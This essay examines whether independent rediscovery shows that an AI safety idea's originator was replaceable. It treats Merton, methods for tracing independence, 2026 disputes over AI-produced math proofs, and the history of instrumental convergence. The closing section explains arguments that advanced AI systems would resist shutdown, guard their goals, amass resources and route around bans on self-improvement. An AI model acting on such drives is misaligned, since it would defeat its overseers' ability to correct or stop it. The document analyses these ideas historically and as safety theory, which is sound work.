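# Independent rediscovery of AI safety ideas as evidence about their counterfactual importance

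## What multiple discovery is and what it can show

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people independently make the same discovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Historians and sociologists have long used such cases to ask how much a discovery depended on the person who made it. The same question arises in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. If a second person reached one of the field's famous arguments unaided, that is evidence that we would have the argument today even if its first author had never written.

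The sociologist Robert Merton shortened "independent multiple discoveries" to "multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he included cases where a scientist makes a discovery years after someone else, unaware of the earlier work. A "singleton" is a discovery with only one known finder, whether a person or a group.

A multiple is informative when the finders arrived independently, meaning that none of them learned the idea, directly or indirectly, from an earlier finder. If the later author got the idea from the earlier one, that is transmission, and it is not evidence about whether the earlier author was replaceable. Two finders may also have learned from the same older work. Each could then have stood in for the other, but the older work's author may still have been essential to both.

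Replaceability is how likely, and how soon, someone else would have supplied an idea if its originator had not. Counterfactual delay is how much later the idea would have arrived. Counterfactual importance is the difference in outcomes between the actual world and one where the originator did not contribute the idea. An idea can have enormous consequences while its originator has very little counterfactual importance, because someone else would have supplied it a few months later.

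### Two ideas from AI safety

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. A machine built to prove theorems and a machine built to make paper clips will both get further if nobody switches them off, and both can use more electricity, money and computing hardware. Neither needs an inbuilt drive for survival or power to seek them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on this claim in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argues that a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level could plausibly end in human extinction. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, places the claim among the premises, next to the thesis that an agent's intelligence does not determine its final goals.

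Specification gaming occurs when a system satisfies the literal objective its designer set but defeats what the designer intended. For example, a cleaning robot scored by how little dirt its camera registers can get a perfect score by covering the camera. When the objective is a reward signal, the number that training pushes a learning system to increase, researchers also call this reward hacking. An experimenter can discover specification gaming by accident in an afternoon, whereas instrumental convergence began as an argument about machines that nobody had yet built. One would therefore expect their histories of rediscovery to differ.

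### The case that discoveries are inevitable

The inference from multiples to inevitability owes much of its credibility to "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper in which the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. According to Merton, such cases suggest that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are focused on the problem. He added that this hypothesis was itself a multiple. Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein were among those who had noticed the pattern and reached the same conclusion, and Francis Bacon had described its main elements about 350 years before Merton.

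Merton had made the stronger claim in a 1961 paper, "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery". He hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), including those that look like singletons. On this view, singletons need a special explanation because multiples are the normal pattern. Merton's sample held 264 multiples from 1600 to 1950, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025).

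A list of multiples, however long, cannot establish that multiples are normal. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* points out, about Ogburn and Thomas, that such lists prove several people can have the same idea, but that their compilers never surveyed all ideas to see how often this happens. Attempts to measure the rate put it at around two or three per cent of papers in some scientific fields, and higher for ideas whose importance people could see in advance. The words "in principle" also make Merton's hypothesis hard to refute. A scientist who reads that someone else has solved the problem will usually stop working on it, so the record can name only one discoverer even when another was close.

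Li and colleagues tried to test the claim on a larger scale. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced their own most-cited reference, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the old one. Papers that displaced the same reference counted as a multiple. If the finders of each discovery appeared independently and at the same average rate, the number of finders per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups are very rare. Instead, they found a long tail in which a few discoveries had far more finders than that model predicts. Merton's 264 cases showed the same pattern.

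They still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Two papers that displace the same reference are competing on the same problem, but they may not be independent. In their own example, they treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having proposed the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, although Watson and Crick had drawn on Franklin's X-ray data. The long tail seems more useful. It suggests that ideas differ greatly in how many people are in a position to find them, or that finders influence one another. In either case, a general law about science can't settle whether a particular idea was inevitable.

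Merton qualified the claim that discoveries are inevitable. He wrote in 1963 that we know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If the number of people working on a problem falls far enough, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a given period. As late as 2014, the mathematician Olle Häggström observed that only a tiny fraction of the many thousands of AI researchers took a serious interest in the control problem, the question of how to keep a superintelligent machine from acting against human interests (*Superintelligence odds and ends V*). With so few people working on early AI safety, there may have been few others who would have made the same discoveries.

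Merton's account also allowed for genius. He thought a great scientist's discoveries would eventually have been made anyway, but by many lesser scientists, each contributing a part. Assessing ideas one at a time is therefore not enough to assess their author. If an author had ten ideas, other people might soon have produced each of them, but no single person would have produced all ten.

### The search for singular discoveries

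The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth took a different lesson from the same history. Wentworth (2024), in *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, asked readers for "singular" discoveries, those that nobody else was anywhere close to making. Multiples are the right thing to study to find the predictable part of humanity's course. But Wentworth argued that a researcher who hopes to change that course should look at singular discoveries, because a discovery that someone else would have made shortly afterwards probably had little counterfactual impact.

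Wentworth knew of no existing list of such discoveries and offered four tentative entries: Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin, and Louis Pasteur's work on germs as the cause of disease. Shannon's theory illustrates the argument well. The closest earlier work Wentworth knew of, notably Harry Nyquist's, was twenty years old and had none of the core theorems, and nobody seemed to have come much closer in between.

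Relativity is a weaker example. Wentworth recalled that Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the mathematics twenty years before Einstein supplied the interpretation. But Lorentz published the key equations in nearly their final form only in 1904, and Poincaré corrected them in June 1905, the month in which Einstein submitted his paper. Others therefore had about one year, rather than twenty, to find the interpretation before Einstein did. Whether penicillin is a singleton depends on whether the discovery was the effect of the mould or the drug. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, notes that others had made similar observations fifty years before Alexander Fleming, though only Fleming's work led to antibiotics.

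One reply to Wentworth doubted that anyone can verify a singleton, except where the world neglected it for a long time. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity are the obvious candidate, but several scientists rediscovered them decades later, so even Mendel's priority does not seem to have changed much. The same reply suggested that the quick acceptance of Shannon's and Einstein's work might be a sign that their fields were ready, with competitors who never got the chance to publish. The commenter would be persuaded by something like a lost proof that turns up in an antique shop after forty years and is still a major advance. This standard is demanding but well reasoned, because the best evidence that a person was hard to replace is a long period in which others had the means and the motive to find the idea and did not.

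### Three claims to keep apart

Arguments about an idea's originator tend to conflate three claims: that the idea matters, that someone was bound to think of it, and that the originator made a difference. Each needs its own evidence. The evidence that an idea matters is what follows from it and what people do with it. Merton observed that independent discovery gives some support to an idea's truth, but he conceded that people have also arrived at errors independently. Independent discovery is much more direct evidence about whether someone was bound to think of the idea. Whether the originator made a difference depends on what would have happened without that person, including how much later the idea would have appeared.

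A person can make an important discovery without affecting science, as the eighteenth-century English scientist Henry Cavendish did. He left many discoveries unpublished, and others later made them again, an example that *Classics in Historiography of Science* takes from Merton's 1961 paper. One of them was the law relating electric current to voltage, which Georg Ohm published in 1827 and which is now called Ohm's law. The law matters a great deal, and it was bound to be found, since Ohm found it without Cavendish's help. Cavendish's discovery of it made no difference to the science of electricity because nobody knew about it. Had he published, the world might have had the law more than forty years sooner. He would then have made a difference, even though the law was just as important and just as certain to be found either way.

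Publishing an idea is not enough for it to have an effect, because other people also have to learn of it, believe it and act on it. Merton used this point to attack an old argument that all but one of the finders in a multiple discovery are superfluous. He called the argument "logically air-tight and sociologically false", since it assumes that a discovery enters science as soon as somebody makes it. Many published findings go unnoticed until someone finds them again, and several finders are more likely to be heard than one. A later finder who gets the idea noticed may therefore matter more than the person who had it first.

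### The value of having an idea earlier

If most important ideas would have come eventually, an originator's contribution is to make them come sooner. Bostrom states this principle at the start of the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, after repeating a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. Bostrom writes that a discovery moves the arrival of information to an earlier date. Its value is therefore the value of having the information sooner than the world would have had it without the discoverer, rather than the value of the information itself. A mathematician who is first to find a famous proof may show great skill but do the world little good if the proof was about to appear anyway.

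Under this principle, a discovery can still be valuable even if someone else would soon have made it. Bostrom allows that having a solution even slightly sooner can be immensely valuable, most plausibly when people use it immediately. If its only immediate use is as a foundation for further theoretical work, that work has to be both important and urgent. A safety argument could meet that condition if engineers need it before they build the systems it concerns. A commenter on Wentworth's post said that a small gain can also grow when important discoveries have to come in a fixed order, because making one a year earlier brings forward all the later ones.

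Häggström calls the principle "wise and balanced" but raises a puzzle about it. Two teams announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a well-known mathematical problem, on the same day. Suppose that they worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing to the first, and that the proof would have taken ten more years if neither team had existed. Then, by the principle, each paper is worth nothing, because the other would have provided the result just as early, even though together they brought it forward by ten years. I don't think this refutes Bostrom's principle, which correctly describes what the world would have lost if only one of the teams had been missing.

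 It does show that such losses do not add up across people, so sharing out credit takes a further rule.

To apply this to an AI safety idea, an analyst first defines what counts as the same idea, so that a vague anticipation is not mistaken for the full argument. The analyst then checks that the discoveries were independent by tracing what each author had read and whom each had talked to. The next step is to estimate how long the idea would have taken to appear without its originator, using the dates of the independent discoveries, the number of people then working on the problem, and the gaps in the surviving record. The analyst then asks how much that delay would have mattered, given when other people took the idea up and what they did with it. It makes sense to divide credit among the discoverers only after these steps.

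## Deciding whether two people independently reached the same idea

A supposed independent rediscovery is evidence that the originator was replaceable only if the two people reached the same idea and neither learned it from the other. Both conditions are hard to check. People who disagree about whether the ideas are the same are often describing them at different levels of detail, and showing independence requires evidence that the idea did not pass from one person to the other.

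### Levels of an idea

People use the word "idea" for anything from a single observation to a technique in daily use. The table divides this range into six levels, using specification gaming as the example.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Observed instance | A cleaning robot covers its camera and gets a perfect score. |
| General claim | Systems that pursue a measured objective often satisfy it in ways their designers did not want. |
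| Argument | Designers can write down only part of what they care about, and a better optimizer is more likely to find high scores that sacrifice the rest. |
| Formal proof or model | A theorem gives conditions under which raising the measured score lowers the true one. |
| Name | Researchers start to call the problem "specification gaming" or "reward hacking". |
| Practical use | Engineers test for the problem before they release a system. |

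People don't have to reach these levels in order. An argument can come before anyone has observed an instance, as it did with instrumental convergence, and a programmer can watch a robot cheat without ever forming a general claim about it. Two people have had the same idea only at the levels they both reached.

The discovery of X-rays shows how much the level of description matters. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895 while working with a Crookes tube, a glass vessel in which an electric current passes through very thin gas. Ione recounts that A. W. Goodspeed and W. J. Jennings, in Pennsylvania, had made X-ray pictures six years earlier and filed them away. William Crookes, who invented the tube, had noticed that photographic plates fogged near it, and blamed defective plates. The discovery is a multiple, and Röntgen came late, if it is described as finding that these tubes leave marks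 on photographic plates. But only Röntgen discovered that the tubes give off unknown rays that pass through solid objects.

Nearly any AI safety idea can be described broadly enough that several people reached it independently, or narrowly enough that only one person or team did. Dozens of novelists have imagined that clever machines might turn against their makers. Far fewer people have argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, and a specific theorem to that effect probably has one author or team. Someone can therefore make an originator look more or less dispensable by choosing how broadly to describe the idea.

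One safeguard is to settle on a description of the idea before looking for other people who had it. How detailed the description should be depends on the effect the idea had. Suppose that a paper on instrumental convergence led some engineers to check whether their system resists being switched off. If a second author's version would have led them to run the same check, the two versions are the same idea for this purpose, even if the reasoning differs. But if the engineers ran the check only because the paper proved a theorem, a second author who made the general claim without the theorem could not have replaced the first.

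Researchers who count multiples in bulk have had to choose a level too, and their results vary enormously. New Things Under the Sun describes several of these attempts:

- Hill and Stein looked for separate teams of structural biologists working on closely related proteins, and found them for 2.9% of proteins.
- Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine. More than one paper introduced the same word in the same year for 197 of 3,488 words, or 5.6%.
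- Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds used disputes at the US patent office, which until 2013 had to decide who was first when two groups filed for substantively the same invention. The office decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, which is about 0.02% of the patents in question.

The highest of these rates is more than 250 times the lowest. Part of the gap must reflect real differences between fields, and between papers and patents. The 5.6% figure is also too high, because it includes authors who used a new word in two papers of their own. Definitions contribute to the gap too, since two papers can share a new word and little else, whereas a patent dispute requires two inventions that match in substance.

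Michaël Bikard's method comes closer to testing whether one paper could have replaced another. He looked for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together in the same parenthesis, reasoning that those authors see both as supporting the same point. He found 10,927 pairs, many with similar wording and close publication dates. The method relies on the judgement of people who used the work, but it can't detect discoveries that nobody cited, and in AI safety early discoveries often go uncited.

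### The objection that many multiples share only a category

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that lists of multiples confuse a category with its members. Two inventors may each have invented "a steam turbine" but built quite different machines. The historian Edward Constant made a similar point in a 1978 article on steam turbines and water wheels. In Gustaf de Laval's early turbine, jets of steam drove a single wheel at very high speed. Charles Parsons instead sent the steam through many rings of blades, each using a small part of the pressure, so the shaft turned more slowly. Parsons's design could be scaled up for ships and power stations, while de Laval's mostly drove small, fast machinery.

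Two people haven't reached the same idea if their ideas share only a general label. This standard would remove many entries from the lists of independent discoveries that sociologists compiled. It would also rule out a claim such as "many people foresaw the dangers of AI", since one of them may have feared unemployment and another a machine that resists correction.

However, differences between two people's work should count against a multiple only when they would have mattered to the people who used the idea. If every difference counted, there would be no multiples, because no two people do identical work. In developing calculus, Newton thought in terms of quantities that change over time, and Leibniz in terms of infinitely small differences. Yet both found a general way to calculate slopes and areas, so a physicist who lacked one version could have used the other. By contrast, a power station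 that needed a large turbine could not have used de Laval's.

### Patinkin's central message

The economist Don Patinkin proposed another test in 1983. He credited a scientist with a discovery only if it was part of the central message of the scientist's work, not just something a later reader could pick out of it. Patinkin developed the test to assess claims that others had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936). He took Keynes's central message to be that changes in total output bring saving and investment into balance, which can leave an economy stuck with high unemployment.

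Other economists had published related ideas before Keynes, among them Michał Kalecki in Poland and a group in Sweden known as the Stockholm School. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* recounts that Patinkin denied that either had anticipated Keynes. Kalecki, for example, had many elements of Keynes's theory, but on Patinkin's reading he used them to explain a different subject, mainly the business cycle.

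Patinkin's test rules out passing remarks. For example, an essay on computer chess might mention in passing that a machine trying to win could stop its owner from unplugging it. That is a version of instrumental convergence, but the essay is about something else, and few readers would have finished it worried about AI. The test also guards against hindsight, since anyone who knows the finished theory will find hints of it in old texts. An analyst can apply the test by checking what an author put in the title and opening, and what the author returned to in later work.

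*Keynes's German Contenders* calls Patinkin's study pathbreaking but objects that his focus on the message of a particular work neglects the established sociology of knowledge. Patinkin's test also causes a problem when the aim is to measure replaceability, because it discards points mentioned only in passing. Authors sometimes mention a point briefly because it seems obvious to them, and if several unconnected authors do this, the point was probably easy to find. It is better to count a passing remark as reaching the general claim, and to credit an author with the developed argument only if it is their central message.

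### Looking for contact between the finders

Niehans (1992), in *Multiple Entdeckungen in der Wirtschaftstheorie*, treats multiple discoveries in economic theory as experiments in the history of science. Independence matters here as it does in an experiment, because an answer that one subject copied from another adds no evidence. A historian cannot keep the discoverers apart and has to look for signs of contact afterwards, preferably starting with the evidence that is easiest to check.

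The first thing to check is whether the later author cites the earlier one. If so, as when Nick Bostrom cited Steve Omohundro on instrumental convergence, one should presume that the later author got the idea from the earlier one. This presumption can be wrong, since authors sometimes find the earlier work when their own is almost finished and add a reference. A missing citation is much weaker evidence that the idea was independent, because blog posts and talks often cite nothing and people forget where they first met an idea.

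Acknowledgements can reveal contact that a reference list does not. An author who thanks someone for comments on a draft was in touch with that person before publication. It is usually still unclear who influenced whom, because the commenter may have contributed the idea or learned it from the author.

Dated drafts can settle the matter. If B wrote the idea down before A had disclosed it to anyone, B didn't learn it from A. Leibniz's notes show that he was working out his calculus in the autumn of 1675, about a year before he read some of Newton's unpublished mathematics in London. Structural biologists routinely create this kind of evidence when they deposit their protein models in a shared databank, which normally keeps them confidential until publication. Hill and Stein used these deposits to tell that two teams had been working on the same thing. AI safety has no such databank, but version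 histories, timestamped posts and archived web pages can provide some of the same evidence. However, a dated draft establishes only what it contains, so a note that records an odd experimental result does not show that its author had the general argument by then.

The next sources to check are correspondence and mailing lists, where ideas often circulate long before anyone publishes them. Much early discussion of AI safety took place on mailing lists and in blog comments, and researchers now exchange ideas in private chats and shared documents that outsiders can't search. Even a very short message can make a rediscovery less independent, because someone who hears that an approach worked learns which approach to try without seeing any details.

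Finally, it helps to check whether the two people had the same teachers or read the same works. Such overlap seldom shows that one learned from the other, but it may show that both learned from a third person. Darwin and Wallace each said that Thomas Malthus's essay on population helped them arrive at natural selection. Ione notes that Darwin was struck that even his chapter headings used Wallace's terms. Their shared reading may explain some of the resemblance.

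The two people's testimony is worth collecting, but they have an interest in the answer. Leibniz and Newton accused each other of plagiarism over calculus. Newton, who was president of the Royal Society, appointed a committee to judge between them. According to Ione, he packed the committee, directed its work and wrote many of its reports. The committee found for Newton, who wrote anonymously in one of the reports that "no one is a proper witness in his own cause". Historians now generally agree that both accusations were false.

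### Why transmission and a common source have different consequences

If B learned the idea from A, B's version isn't evidence that A was replaceable, even if B developed it brilliantly and had many more readers. If A and B instead drew separately on an earlier author, C, each could have replaced the other, but C may still have been essential to both. Without Darwin, the world would probably still have had Wallace's theory of natural selection. But Darwin and Wallace both drew on Malthus, so their cases don't show whether anyone else would have supplied his contribution.

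Suppose C publishes a premise, for instance that a machine can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off. A and B each read C and separately develop the full argument for instrumental convergence. D reads A and writes a popular version. E reads none of them and works out both the premise and the argument alone.

```
C  (premise)
├── A  (full argument)
│   └── D  (popular version of A's argument)
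└── B  (full argument)

E  (premise and full argument, no link to the others)
```

Four people have published the argument, but only A, B and E arrived at it independently. To see how replaceable someone was, we can remove that person and everyone who depended on them, then count the independent arrivals that remain in the tree.

| Person removed | Others who drop out | Independent arrivals left |
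|---|---|---|
| A | D | 2 (B and E) |
| B | nobody | 2 (A and E) |
| C | A, B and D | 1 (E) |
| D | nobody | 3 (A, B and E) |
| E | nobody | 2 (A and B) |

C is the hardest person to replace, although C never stated the full argument. An analyst who counted names on title pages would have missed this and thought that A had three possible substitutes instead of two.

We rarely know for certain whether someone reached an idea independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that B saw A's draft at a workshop. B then counts as 0.7 of an independent arrival when we remove A, and the expected number left falls from 2 to 1.7. If E attended the same workshop, the doubts about B and E are linked, because one talk by A could have informed both. Adding their separate probabilities of independence still gives the right average, but it doesn't show how likely it is that neither was independent and A had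 no substitute.

Excluding everyone influenced by C is also too strict in some cases, because without C, A and B might have found the premise elsewhere or worked it out when they needed it. If C wrote a standard textbook, plenty of other people could have written a similar one, so the shared source hardly matters. It matters most when C was the only person who had published the premise.

### Two cases from 2026

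Independence is harder to establish now that AI models make discoveries. Models from different companies are presumably trained on much of the same published work, so any two will almost always share sources. A model may also have learned an idea in training without anyone at the company knowing, and its account of where the idea came from isn't reliable.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. It held that every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, where $n$ is the number of variables and $c$ is some positive constant. OpenAI's algorithm needs about $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, leaving aside a smaller factor, according to Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For large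 $n$, this is fewer than $2^{cn}$ for any fixed positive $c$. The algorithm also handles formulas with longer clauses and counts their solutions. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that also needs fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps for any fixed positive $c$ when $n is large, and that counts solutions.

The two companies plainly reached the same general result. Whether they had the same argument depends on how closely their algorithms match. We can't tell from the publication dates whether the companies worked independently. OpenAI announced its proof first, in a paper dated October 25, and Anthropic's paper appeared on October 27. Anthropic credits the discovery to an internal Claude model, but the date of its paper doesn't show when the model found the algorithm, or whether anyone at the company had already heard of OpenAI's result. A draft dated before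 OpenAI's announcement would show that the model did not learn the algorithm from that announcement.

Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs. These were follow-ups to the announced result, like D's popular version in the family tree, so the four write-ups represent at most two independent discoveries. If the two companies did work independently, their results are good evidence that neither company was essential, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of the researchers whose published work was available to both models.

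The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is more complicated. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether these equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been applying the same strategy, known as forcing, to the Euler equations, a simpler version without viscosity. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster says they succeeded on August 15, though they had not yet published.

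The two sides agree that word of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work reached OpenAI in some form. OpenAI writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it began on September 1, after hearing a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. It later realized that the rumour concerned the pair. The rumour was wrong, because they had solved the Euler problem and not Navier–Stokes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too" (Mills, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Even on OpenAI's account, then, the timing of its work was not independent of theirs. OpenAI might still have done the work soon without them, because it had been training a much stronger model since August 28 and had reason to try it on hard problems.

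Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about the method. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and turned to forcing after it learned of the pair's work. He found this suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else using that approach. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It says it gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents, including the two versions that ask for a blowup. Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", which Buckmaster disputes. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar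 to the pair's.

That similarity is weaker evidence of transmission than it first appears. The official statement of the prize problem allows an outside force in the two versions that ask for a blowup, so a group of agents assigned to one of them could have considered forcing without a tip. The particular way of building the force is more distinctive, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published work on it. Buckmaster credits them with the ideas behind his own results. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's paper also places its proof in a line of research that includes theirs. Quanta Magazine reports that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. In the family tree, they are C. Whether or not ideas passed between the rivals, neither side's success is evidence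 that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were replaceable.

OpenAI's products are a second possible route. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that he got no answer when he asked whether the company had trained the model on them. OpenAI at first said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI later told *The New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. That period includes the August 15 advance, but not drafts from earlier in the project. Buckmaster has said that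 he does not know whether OpenAI used the data and that he is "not accusing anyone of anything".

Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, and OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all of its prompts. The prompts would show what OpenAI's staff told the agents, but an investigator would also need the training records, which OpenAI holds, to find out what the model had already learned.

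## Instrumental convergence: tracing who reached it and from whom

Writers on AI risk usually credit instrumental convergence to two people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its present name. Bostrom had read and cited Omohundro's papers, so the shared credit doesn't show that he would have reached the idea without Omohundro. Finding out whether anyone reached it independently requires comparing the two arguments and then looking for people who had the idea before 2007.

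### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, explains the reasoning with a chess-playing robot. The reasoning applies whatever software the robot runs on, as long as the robot picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

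Once such a system is capable enough, it can change its own software or hardware. A faster algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a faulty change that altered its goal would do harm in every later game too. Omohundro inferred that the robot would study itself carefully and make its goals explicit before changing anything. He thought forbidding self-improvement was hopeless, because a capable system would look for a way around the ban, perhaps by building a separate program to do the forbidden computation.

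The next step comes from economics. A utility function $u$ gives each outcome $o$ a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome if the agent takes that action:

$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

Omohundro relied on the expected utility theorem, which grew out of John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. He said an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility for some utility function and some set of probabilities, or others can exploit it, making it lose resources without getting anything it values in return. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off.

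Competition in a market or an ecosystem creates pressure to fix only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A self-improving machine could look for every possible weakness in itself and remove those that were easy enough to fix. Omohundro concluded that almost all sufficiently powerful systems would approach the same design, the rational agent of economic theory.

The drives follow from this design. The robot will protect its utility function, because a future version that valued something else would play less chess. It will resist being switched off, because a robot that is off plays no chess. It will also try to acquire space, time, matter and energy, because they help with almost any goal. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting others in the process. Omohundro compared the result to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

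Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the case for self-protection to a single example: a robot that wants to play good chess should avoid being turned off if it can't play while off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but very smart adults kept arguing against it. An idea that is easy to follow once stated may be hard to think of, so the nephew's quick understanding is weak evidence of how soon someone else would have found it.

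The short version does not need the expected utility theorem. Omohundro needed the theorem to extend the conclusion from chess robots to systems of any design, but the theorem isn't enough by itself. A machine can satisfy it even if its goal is to be switched off, or if its goals concern only what it does in the next second. The drives appear only if the machine also has goals about later events that it could influence by staying active.

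### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom made that condition explicit. He began with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, people can't tell what a machine's goals are just from knowing that it is very intelligent. He proposed that they could still predict some of its behaviour from the means that nearly any goal would require.

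Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things would increase an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five such things: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

He qualified each of them. An agent has an instrumental reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future. Even then, software that can copy itself need not care about any one copy, so keeping its goals may matter more to it than survival. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Better technology is useful to an agent only if it is worth the resources needed to develop it and learn to use it. Expansion may not benefit an agent that faces equally powerful rivals.

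A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit how many resources an agent will use. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. It would stop only if checking had some relevant drawback or another action had higher expected utility.

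### Where the two arguments differ

Omohundro's argument relies on self-improvement and the expected utility theorem, while Bostrom's needs neither. Bostrom doubted one of Omohundro's steps. Philosophers have long known that a bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that is certain to lose it money. Bostrom replied that an agent that expects no such bookmakers, or refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent and may even gain by saving effort.

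Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims also differ in strength. Omohundro made his about almost every sufficiently powerful system, while Bostrom referred only to many agents with a wide range of goals. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He noted that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's argument relies on fewer assumptions, so a philosopher who rejects the expected utility theorem as a guide to real machines could still accept it. These differences matter much less to an engineer, who could have taken the same idea from either paper and decided to test whether a system resists shutdown.

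### Bostrom's debt to Omohundro

In a footnote, Bostrom called Omohundro's two 2008 papers "pioneering" and wrote that his own treatment differed in some substantial ways, "although the underlying idea is the same". *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) also says that Bostrom refined Omohundro's claim. Bostrom got the idea from Omohundro, so his paper is not evidence that someone else would have reached it without Omohundro.

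One could object that Bostrom might have worked out the idea alone and added the citation later. The details of the two papers make this less likely. Omohundro named three circumstances in which a system might change its own utility function:

- The function might refer to itself, as with the odd goal of having a stored function that always equals zero.
- Storing the function might cost so much that it pays to delete parts the system never expects to use.
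- In a conflict, the system might visibly adopt a taste for revenge in order to deter attackers.

Bostrom listed four exceptions, and three of them correspond closely to Omohundro's. He added only the case where other agents care what the system's goals are. Anyone thinking about powerful machines might list survival and resources, but few would think of the space needed to store a utility function, which Omohundro himself thought unlikely to matter.

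Omohundro credited the revenge case to the researcher Carl Shulman, whose comments also led to other additions to Omohundro's paper. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), Shulman later argued that the drives are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so, since cooperation may then serve it better. Bostrom cited this paper next to his own version of the exception, which makes Shulman a second link between Omohundro and Bostrom.

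Bostrom's earlier writing contains an example but not the general claim. In his 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", he imagined a superintelligence that turns the Earth and then parts of space into facilities for making paperclips. Those facilities are closely tied to that machine's goal, so to reach instrumental convergence he would have had to argue that machines with quite different goals would take over the same resources.

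Bostrom may in turn have influenced Omohundro. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro described the drives as "instrumental subgoals" that appear in a wide variety of systems, which is close to Bostrom's wording.

### Yudkowsky's statement of 2001

A better candidate for an independent arrival is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which came six years before Omohundro's paper. Its section "Convergent Subgoals" opens with the claim that certain subgoals are "convergent across multiple possible supergoals" and will appear even if nobody designs them. A supergoal is what Bostrom later called a final goal.

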